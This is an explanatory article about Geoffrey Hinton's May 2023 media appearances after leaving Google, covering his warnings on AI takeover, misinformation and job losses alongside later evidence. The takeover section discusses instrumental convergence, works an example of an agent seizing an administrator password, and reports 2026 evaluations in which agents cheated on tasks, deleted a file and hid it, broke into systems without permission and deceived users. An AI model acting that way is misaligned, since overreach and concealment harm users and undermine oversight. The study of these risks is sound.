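# Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 interview on CBC Radio's The Current

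## Hinton's departure from Google and the CBC interview

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and one of the founders of the branch of artificial intelligence that produced ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023, at 75, he left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and he spent much of that May doing so in newspapers and on the air. His interview with Matt Galloway, host of the CBC Radio morning programme *The Current*, is dated to that month, but no recording, transcript or press report of it has surfaced. Its exact date, length and content remain unconfirmed.

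In the first week of May 2023, Hinton spoke to Nil Köksal on *As It Happens*, an evening radio interview programme on CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. That was a separate conversation from the interview on *The Current*, with a different host, and the two could easily be confused.

### What Hinton helped to build

Hinton has spent his whole career on neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection it arrived through, then adds up the results. With inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and strengths w₁, w₂, w₃, the sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The unit then applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero, and passes on the result. Researchers call the connection strengths weights. The weights hold what the network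 has learned, so copying them to another computer also copies the learning.

A network's weights start out random, and training improves them a little at a time. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by a single weight of 0.5. Given an input of 2, it outputs 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. Because the slope is negative, a slightly larger weight would make the error smaller. Adding 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 brings the weight to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and reduces the error to 1.44. A few more rounds bring the output very close to 3.

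A useful network has millions or billions of weights arranged in layers, and a weight near the input affects the answer only through the layers after it. Backpropagation accounts for these indirect effects. The program runs an example forward through the layers and measures the error at the end. Then it works backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule from calculus to calculate how the error changes with each weight, all in a single pass. It adjusts every weight slightly and moves on to the next example.

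In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper in *Nature* that made backpropagation famous. It showed that a network trained this way learns useful features in its middle layers without anyone specifying them. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a question-and-answer piece from the week the news of his departure broke, Aaron Brindle credited Hinton with "creating the core algorithm" behind modern training. That credit is generous, because others had derived versions of backpropagation in the 1970s, and the 1986 paper's contribution was to show what it was good for.

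For a long time it was not very useful, mainly because computers were too slow. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the writer Joshua Rothman explained that computers became about a billion times faster over the decades, and the number of artificial neurons they could simulate grew on the same scale. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now known as AlexNet in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The three formed a company around the work and sold it to Google for $44 million, according to Cornwall Seaway News' *World entering ‘period of uncertainty’ as AI makes advances*, a wire story from June 2023.

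Hinton joined Google in 2013. Sutskever became a leading scientist at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). In 2018 Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* traces the label "Godfathers of AI" to that award, and headlines in May 2023 usually called Hinton "the godfather". He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

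The systems that alarmed him were large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Given the words so far, the model outputs a probability for every word that might follow. If it gave probability p to the word that came next, the error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights, as it would for photographs. Companies train the model further, partly on human ratings, to make it a usable assistant. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs again. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to *Rage Against the Machine*, Toronto Life's profile of Hinton.

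### Leaving Google

The public learned of Hinton's departure on Monday, May 1, 2023, from a report by Cade Metz in the *New York Times*, which ran the story on its front page the next morning. Hinton may have resigned a month earlier, as the *New Statesman* podcast episode *A warning from the godfathers of AI* (2023) dates the resignation to March 31.

Hinton told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he still had the job. He also said it was hard to see how to stop "the bad actors" from using the technology for bad purposes. *Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns AI becoming increasingly dangerous*, a short item on the Canadian business site The Logic, quoted that line. Readers could have concluded that he had quit to attack his employer, and Hinton evidently thought so too, because he posted a correction on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he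 had left to speak about AI's dangers "without considering how it impacts Google", and added that Google had "acted very responsibly".

That correction matters because people still sometimes describe him as a whistleblower. A whistleblower reveals something about an employer, whereas Hinton was worried about where the technology was heading and about competition between companies and between countries, which he thought would make it very hard for anyone to slow down. His praise for Google applied only to the time before it came under competitive pressure. In Metz's report, he called the company a "proper steward" of the technology up to the previous year, before Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and Google hurried to respond.

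Hinton's age and a change of mind about the science also contributed to his departure. He told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire. He had long believed that machines capable of reasoning were much further off, but large language models persuaded him that they were close. (The next section covers what he thought such machines might do if people lost control of them.) In *The Godfather in Conversation*, a University of Toronto interview at his home in London, he said he was "just sounding the alarm" and did not claim to know how things would turn out.

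Metz also reported that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. This became one of the most repeated details of the story, usually without Hinton's remark that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." His regret was mild and stayed that way. On a call with reporters after the Nobel announcement in October 2024, he said that in the same circumstances he would do the same again, though he worried about where it might lead. He also kept ties to the industry. Brindle's piece appeared on the website of Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies and in which Hinton is an investor.

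### *The Current* and Matt Galloway

*The Current* has aired on CBC Radio One, the broadcaster's national talk network, since November 2002. It runs on weekday mornings, from 8:37 to 10 in most of the country, with a few long interviews and documentaries in each episode. CBC created it partly because critics had complained that the previous morning show, which was recorded in advance, could not switch to live news on September 11, 2001. The investigative journalist Anna Maria Tremonti hosted it until 2019.

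Galloway took over in January 2020. He had spent most of the previous decade presenting *Metro Morning*, CBC's local breakfast programme in Toronto, the city where Hinton taught and where he and his students built AlexNet. CBC now describes *The Current* as offering three stories a day and "conversations with big thinkers". Three of the programme's segments released in July 2023 ran from about twelve to twenty-five minutes, so a guest at that time could expect to have time to make an argument and answer some follow-up questions. How Galloway used that time with Hinton is unknown.

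### Hinton on CBC in May 2023

The best running record of Hinton's media appearances that month comes from his university's Faculty of Arts & Science, which posted a list of its members in the news every Friday. The five lists from May 5 to June 2 cover all of May, but they need to be read carefully.

The University of Toronto (2023) listed *As It Happens* under May 2, along with eleven other outlets, including the *New York Times* and the *Toronto Sun*. However, *Canadian artificial intelligence leader Geoffrey Hinton piles on fears of computer takeover*, a CBC News article from that week which another website reposted, says Hinton spoke to Köksal "on Wednesday", which was May 3. CBC News is probably right, because it was reporting on its own network within days, while the university grouped a dozen items under one date and had no heading for May 3.

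The article quotes one sentence from the conversation: "In a few years time they may be significantly more intelligent than people." Most of the rest concerns a talk Hinton gave the same Wednesday at EmTech Digital, a technology conference where, by CBC's account, most other participants had come to celebrate AI. In a rather dry tone, the article remarks on Hinton's "rock-star-like media coverage" and the irritation of people who had given similar warnings for years. It calls him a latecomer but grants that his voice added weight. It also mentions his fear that AI would take jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor.

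The second list, the University of Toronto's of May 12, 2023, contains a clear mistake, or at least very loose wording. Its May 8 entry says Hinton shared his decision to leave Google with *Front Burner*, CBC's daily news podcast, but the guest that day was Bengio, who was calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems. CBC's description of the 29-minute episode, *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat*, mentions Hinton only as the colleague who had recently quit. The university seems to have used the same sentence for every outlet that covered the story, whether or not Hinton had spoken to it. Its entry for *As It Happens* has the same wording, and would prove little without the CBC News article to back it up.

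The lists show no CBC interview with Hinton for the rest of the month. The University of Toronto's list of May 19, 2023 does not mention him, and the list of May 26 has only articles about him, in the *Toronto Star*, *Forbes* and *The Globe and Mail*. In the *Globe* article, the chemist John Polanyi compared Hinton's warnings to nuclear concerns. The last list, dated June 2, includes CBC's website among the outlets reporting that Hinton was the first to sign a public statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". It also contains the only mention of *The Current* in the five lists, for a May 29 appearance by Rahul Krishnan, an assistant professor in Hinton's old department, to discuss AI in medicine.

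The lists are too incomplete to show that Galloway never interviewed Hinton that May. They leave out at least two broadcast interviews that certainly happened. Marco Werman of the public radio programme *The World* interviewed Hinton on Tuesday, May 2, as the Deseret News reported the next day. Hari Sreenivasan also interviewed him at length on American public television, and the transcript is in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), dated May 9. The university's staff could also have missed a morning interview on *The Current*.

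## The warning that AI could take control from people

What Hinton told Galloway remains unknown, but he made much the same argument in interview after interview that month. He was bluntest with Köksal on *As It Happens*. Goodyear reports in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* that Hinton said it was conceivable that advanced intelligence "could just take over from us", which "would mean the end of people". By a takeover, he meant AI systems gaining control that people could not take back.

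Hinton argued that machines will probably become more intelligent than people, because large language models seem to learn better than brains do and copies of a model can pool what they learn. He argued that people will give these machines goals, and that gaining control helps with almost any goal. Since less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, people might be unable to stop the machines. The claims about control were mostly conjecture, while those about learning rested largely on facts that engineers could already check in 2023.

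### Digital and biological learning

On PBS, Hinton told Sreenivasan that large language models had about a trillion connection strengths, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. He took this as a strong sign that they had a better way of getting information into their connections. His multiplier was an impression, not a measurement, and it varied. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes him as saying "hundreds of times" to MIT Technology Review, while Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he said a thousand times at the EmTech Digital conference. If a thousand is right, each connection in the model holds 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain.

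The connection counts and the breadth of knowledge are observations, but the better learning method is a rather shaky inference from them. Many of the brain's connections deal with sight, movement and other things a chatbot never has to do. The model has also read far more than a person can. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years would read about 3 billion words. Meta's LLaMA, a language model released in February 2023, trained on roughly a trillion, more than 300 times as many. So networks can store what they learn from an enormous amount of reading in relatively few connections, but it doesn't follow that they learn more than a person from the same reading. A child learns to talk from much less language than any of these models needed.

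Hinton answered that once a model has finished its main training, it can pick up a new task from a handful of examples. He thought that people did not learn faster than models at that stage. In PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023), he also acknowledged that the brain runs on 30 watts, while training a large model takes something like a megawatt, which is about 33,000 times as much.

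Hinton said on PBS that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what someone is saying. He was responding to people who doubted that the models understood anything, since all they did was predict the next word. As a private test, he had asked PaLM, a Google language model, a year or two earlier to explain why certain jokes were funny, and its success had slightly shocked him.

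The point about copies is much better supported. On PBS, Hinton gave the example of a model running on 10,000 pieces of hardware. Every copy starts with the same weights, learns from different data and then shares what it has learned with the rest. Suppose two copies of a toy network each have a single weight of 0.5. One copy's examples would raise the weight by 0.4, and the other's would lower it by 0.1. Both copies apply the average change, +0.15, and move to 0.65, so each now reflects examples that only the other saw. If 10,000 copies read a million words each, every copy benefits from 10 billion words, or more than three lifetimes of reading at the pace above.

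This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so people have to use language instead. Hinton put the rate at trillions of bits a second for machines and hundreds for people, and his figure for people was, if anything, too high. A 15-word sentence takes about five seconds to say. At roughly 10 bits a word, allowing for how predictable English is, it carries 150 bits, or 30 bits a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Saying that much aloud would take about 107 billion sentences, or some 17,000 years of talking without a break. The gap in useful knowledge is smaller, though still vast, because many of the bits are redundant and a good sentence draws on what the listener already knows.

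Companies were already training large models by pooling what their copies learned. Hinton overstated the effect at EmTech when he said, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This was true of copies during training, but the copies of ChatGPT that the public used in 2023 had fixed weights and learned nothing lasting from their conversations until the company next updated them.

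### From a goal to control

Geoff Bennett, the presenter of PBS News Hour, asked Hinton why an AI would want to manipulate anyone, and whether that would need some form of sentience. Hinton set sentience aside and gave the example of someone who wants to get to the airport and so forms a subgoal, such as finding a taxi. He said an AI system that can form subgoals will arrive at one that helps with all the others: "get more control, get more power". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described a version of this idea in 2008, and philosophers call it instrumental convergence.

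Hinton's conclusion depends on what the system's goal leaves out, such as a penalty for exceeding its permissions. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, has a 60% chance of finishing a job with the access it has and a 90% chance with an administrator's password. If only finishing counts, the agent does better by getting the password, whatever the job is. Now suppose its training adds a penalty for exceeding its permissions, equal to half the value of a finished job. Taking the password then scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while staying within its limits scores 0.6.

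It is almost a truism that control is useful for most goals, but in 2023 it was an assumption that AI systems would pursue control and be capable enough to gain it. Hinton said at EmTech that his "big worry" was that sooner or later someone would build in the ability to create subgoals. Early experiments such as AutoGPT, a program that strings together a chatbot's answers to carry out simple projects, already created subgoals in a crude way.

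Hinton expected AI to gain power mainly through manipulation. He told Bennett that an adult can ask a two-year-old to choose between peas and cauliflower, and the child doesn't realise it could refuse both. A machine that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli could manipulate adults in the same way, without needing a body. According to Brown, he told the EmTech audience that machines that couldn't pull a lever themselves could still persuade people to do it.

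Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, later objected that such systems are not beings, only "interactive fiction" that imitates the language of beings. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the exchange in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*. Marcus's objection is a good one to Hinton's looser talk of creating new beings, but it is weaker against the subgoal argument, which applies to any system that plans well, whether or not it is conscious.

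Finally, Hinton appealed to experience, telling Jake Tapper of CNN on May 2 that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*). By late 2025 he gave only one example, a baby controlling its mother (Zhao, 2025). The observation is fair but proves little, because nearly all the cases are animals that evolved by competing, and in none of them did the less intelligent party design the other. People do sometimes control cleverer people, as when politicians command generals, but there the gap is small and the law gives the politicians authority. Nobody has had the chance to observe whether control could survive a gap like the one between an adult and a two-year-old.

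### How soon, and what to do

Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In early May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, "without much confidence". By the end of the month he was stressing the near end of that range, and told NPR that such machines were "maybe only five years away" (Allyn, 2023, *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI*).

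Hinton may have given a figure of five years partly because he felt unable to see further ahead. On PBS he compared prediction to looking into fog, which is clear for a short distance and then becomes a wall, and he put the wall at about five years. His estimates also concerned only intelligence. He described a takeover as a possibility but gave no dates for it, except to say that there might be no people left in a few hundred years.

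Hinton said repeatedly that he did not know how to prevent AI from taking control. "I don't have a solution at present," he told Tapper, and he told the EmTech audience that he was not sure one existed, according to Fortune (2023). He had refused to sign that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought the research would continue in China. He wanted more money and talent devoted to AI's dangers. He roughly estimated that they received 1% of spending while development received 99%, and he thought the split should be closer to even. His one hopeful point was that no government wants to lose control to a machine, so rivals might cooperate on this as they did to avoid nuclear war.

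### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea that machines would dominate people "simply because they are smarter". He said that even among humans, the most dominant are "definitely not the smartest", citing examples from politics and business. He had given his reasons in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, where they argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals that had to compete to survive. Machines have no such history and engineers choose their objectives, so LeCun expected that engineers could design them to be safe.

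Hinton's airport example already answers LeCun's point about evolution, I think convincingly. A system needs no urge to dominate if control is merely useful for what people asked it to do. But the example doesn't refute the point about design, since a designer could in principle build in the penalty that makes grabbing the password not worth the risk.

Hinton doubted that design would keep AI harmless, for two reasons. He told Bennett that many of the organisations developing AI are defence departments, some of which would like to build in "kill people of a particular kind". He also expected that a system able to write programs would find ways around its restrictions. By 2026 he had added a third, commercial pressure, saying that a race to build the smartest AI would not produce machines that are nice to people. Yoshua Bengio took a middle position. He had seen no solid argument that ruled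 out risks on the scale Hinton feared, but warned that too much fear "can be paralyzing".

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Hinton's forecast about intelligence has held up well so far. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the proof, which came through Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Six months before the proof, Hinton had predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, which now looks cautious. But mathematics may be a special case because, as Hinton pointed out, a machine working in a closed system can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures without new data.

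Experts and superforecasters gave dates later than Hinton's range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their forecasts of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in prediction contests, said 2047. But this milestone is stricter than Hinton's, because a single occupation where AI lagged would delay it. The panel also answered in April and May, before the Riemann proof.

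The evidence on control is harder to interpret. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the results under "Loss of control". The company tests each of 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. In December 2026, the cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

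Such large differences suggest that training matters a great deal, which supports LeCun's view. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also supports it. Every model sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises, but more capable models did not do so more often. The rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report. But AISI also warned that even at a constant rate, cheating could do more damage as models become better at it and harder to catch, which is closer to Hinton's view.

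During tests in 2026, models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, broke into real outside systems without permission. In an assessment of its own four cases published that September, Anthropic found that its models had been reckless, pursuing their task even when this could cause harm, and biased in their reasoning, explaining away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In a simulation of the worst case, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model involved in the real incident.

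Hinton and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel interpreted the incidents differently when they spoke to CNN that August. Hinton expected smarter systems to show "more and more complex intentions" and a growing ability to escape control, while Goertzel said the models were "just trying to complete their goals" (Egan, *Godfather of AI*). The evidence from Anthropic fits Goertzel's description better, because it shows reckless attempts to finish a task and no sign of a drive for control.

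That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Hinton's argument never required such a drive. It requires systems that overstep their limits when doing so helps with a task, and these systems did. Nobody has shown the larger step he predicted, in which a system gathers power in general because power is useful for everything. The agents took access for the job at hand. Some agents have also hidden what they did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an independent evaluator, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception.

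## The warnings about misinformation and lost jobs

Hinton deliberately spent less time on misinformation and job losses than on the risk of machines taking control. In the PBS News Hour transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, he mentions fake news, polarisation and unemployment, says many other people talk about those risks, and moves on to the one he wants to discuss. Misinformation and job losses had already begun in 2023, so there is more evidence about them than about a takeover.

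### Cheap fakes and elections

Hinton told the *New York Times* that fake pictures, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Prakash (2023) repeated the quote the same day in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. In Hinton's view, AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce, so bad actors produce far more of them, and some sway voters. Later that month Allyn, in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, paraphrased him as fearing sophisticated disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections.

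Hinton also had a remedy for fakes, though he had none for an AI takeover. On PBS he proposed treating them like counterfeit money, with a serious penalty for making them and another for knowingly passing them on. He suggested that anyone who produced an AI video without disclosing that it was AI-generated might go to jail for ten years. He had put the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders, who liked it, but Hinton expected resistance because "some politicians would like to lose democracy".

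Hinton gave the Brexit vote as a precedent, saying it was fairly clear that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had affected it by pumping out fake news. This was a poor example, because Britain's Information Commissioner had investigated and reported in 2020 that the company was not involved in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries.

The main academic reply, *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), came within months and argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". False content was already plentiful and easy to produce, and most people saw little of it. The minority who sought it out had more than they could read, so making more would change little. Better quality might not make it more convincing either, because a crude video can look more authentic than a polished one. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary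 of the argument, AI also does little to improve the systems for delivering messages tailored to each reader, and most recipients ignore such messages.

The elections of 2024 mostly went the way these critics expected. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world, asking what the AI was for and what similar content would have cost without it. Half the cases were not deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

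One well-known case supports Hinton's point about cost. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. But nobody repeated this on that scale, and AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. The consultant behind the calls faced a $6 million fine and felony charges, roughly the treatment Hinton had recommended, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

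*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI in 2024. Brookings objected that there was too little data to call 2024 the AI election that wasn't. The objection is reasonable, since *WIRED*'s database could contain only the cases that somebody noticed. But it doesn't prove Hinton's prediction, and a flood of misinformation big enough to stop the average person from knowing what is true should have been easy to notice.

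Campaigns' own use of AI has grown since then. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025, and ran AI-detection software on them. The software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. Both figures are rough, and the image figure is probably too low, because in a test the image detector missed AI pictures more often than it wrongly flagged real ones.

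The same study partly tests Hinton's labelling idea. By 2025, twenty-six states had passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it, though none has tried ten-year sentences. The researchers checked 505 posts on X with images that the software had flagged and found no disclosure on any of them. Across all offices, candidates in states with such a law used about as much AI as candidates elsewhere. However, most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so many of these campaigns may not have broken any rule.

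Foreign governments use the tools too. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed it with locals who apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

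OpenAI sees only what happens on its own service and has an interest in looking vigilant, so its account is partial. Still, the account fits the critics' view that misinformation is harder to distribute than to produce. The Russian operation needed an institution with real staff to serve as the source of its documents, and the comments failed to spread even though they cost almost nothing to produce.

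### Persuasion by chatbots

The 2023 argument was mainly about fakes that people would see in their feeds. Researchers have since tested chatbots that argue with one person at a time, and their results are more worrying.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A 10-point shift might take someone from 45 to 55 on the scale, so these figures don't measure the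 percentage of people who changed sides.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than a point to its persuasiveness. Providing more information had a much larger effect, but it reduced accuracy. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to make things up produced more false claims and was no more convincing.

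The effects were smaller when the subject was a real candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate the model favoured rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. Voters outside an experiment can also close the chat window.

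By 2026 AI could beat experts at persuasion in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching. The people they were trying to persuade were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had made things up barely correlated with the share of inaccurate claims they were given.

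When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wanted a lasting effect would probably have to keep the conversations going.

It would also have to start these conversations, which is harder. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. If 1% of a million voters agree to chat with a bot that persuades one in ten of them, the bot wins 1,000 people. An advertisement that reaches half of the million and persuades one in a hundred wins 5,000. After two survey experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74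 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up.

The obvious exception is a company whose chatbot people already use every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the firms that build these models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Hinton made a similar point to the American network CBS in March 2023, before he left Google: "You don't want some big for-profit companies to decide what is true." The experiments support that remark better than his line about fakes, which got far more attention.

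### Drudge work and who gains

Hinton claimed no special knowledge about jobs. CEPR's *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth* (2023) quotes a *New York Times* passage that lists paralegals, personal assistants and translators among the workers chatbots could replace. "It takes away the drudge work," Hinton told the *Times*. "It might take away more than that."

Hinton explained how AI could lead to job losses two days later at EmTech Digital. According to a machine transcript, Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he said he knew someone who answered letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take 25 minutes, but it took five when ChatGPT wrote the draft and the person checked it.

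One person working the new way can answer 96 letters in an eight-hour day, which used to take five people. Whether the other four lose their jobs depends on how many letters there are to answer. Cheaper replies probably don't lead to many more complaints to a health service, so Hinton's worry makes sense here. In other kinds of work, a lower price brings in more customers, and a firm may keep everyone.

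He still expected the gains to go to the rich. He told the EmTech audience that a wider gap between rich and poor would make society more violent, and he suggested that a basic income for everybody might soften the effect. The economic think tank CEPR replied, on the day the *Times* story appeared, that huge productivity growth would be good news for inflation and for Social Security, the American state pension. It argued that any growth in inequality would be the fault of rules such as patents and copyright, which governments can change. CEPR overstated the disagreement. Hinton said on PBS that losing jobs to machines would be great in a decent society, and that the danger was "not A.I.'s fault". He and CEPR differed mainly over whether anyone would change the rules.

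### The radiologists

Hinton had made a specific forecast about jobs at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because it was obvious that within five years AI would do better than they did. He added that it might take ten.

The five years ended in 2021. In May 2023, Hinton told PBS that the use of AI to read scans was "slightly slower than I expected, but it's coming". Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* found that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they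 would now have a serious shortage of radiologists.

AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, and hospitals use it widely, but Hinton was wrong about what this would mean for radiologists' jobs. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising scans. If AI took over all the interpretation, radiologists would still have to do the other 64% of the work for each patient, so each could handle 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, times as many patients. In the complaint-letter example, by comparison, one worker could handle five times as many letters. Demand for scans has grown fast enough to absorb a 1.6-fold gain, and the actual gain has been smaller because radiologists usually check what the software finds.

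Hinton conceded to Lohr that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The ten-year version of his forecast expired in late 2026. One bad forecast is not enough to predict what will happen to paralegals, but it is a good reason to be more cautious about his dates for when jobs will disappear than about his dates for when machines will be able to do new things.

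### Employment since 2023

Two large studies from 2025 reached rather different conclusions about the effect of AI on work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, which cover millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared people of the same age at the same firm. Comparing people within a firm removes the effect of cuts that a struggling firm makes across all kinds of jobs. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall.

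This is the best evidence that Hinton was right about something in the job market. It also suggests a mechanism he did not mention, in which firms keep their experienced staff and stop hiring beginners. But the comparison within firms cannot rule out every other cause. Technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and programming is also one of the occupations most exposed to AI. The authors found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which weakens overhiring as an explanation.

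In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, accounting and programming. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time.

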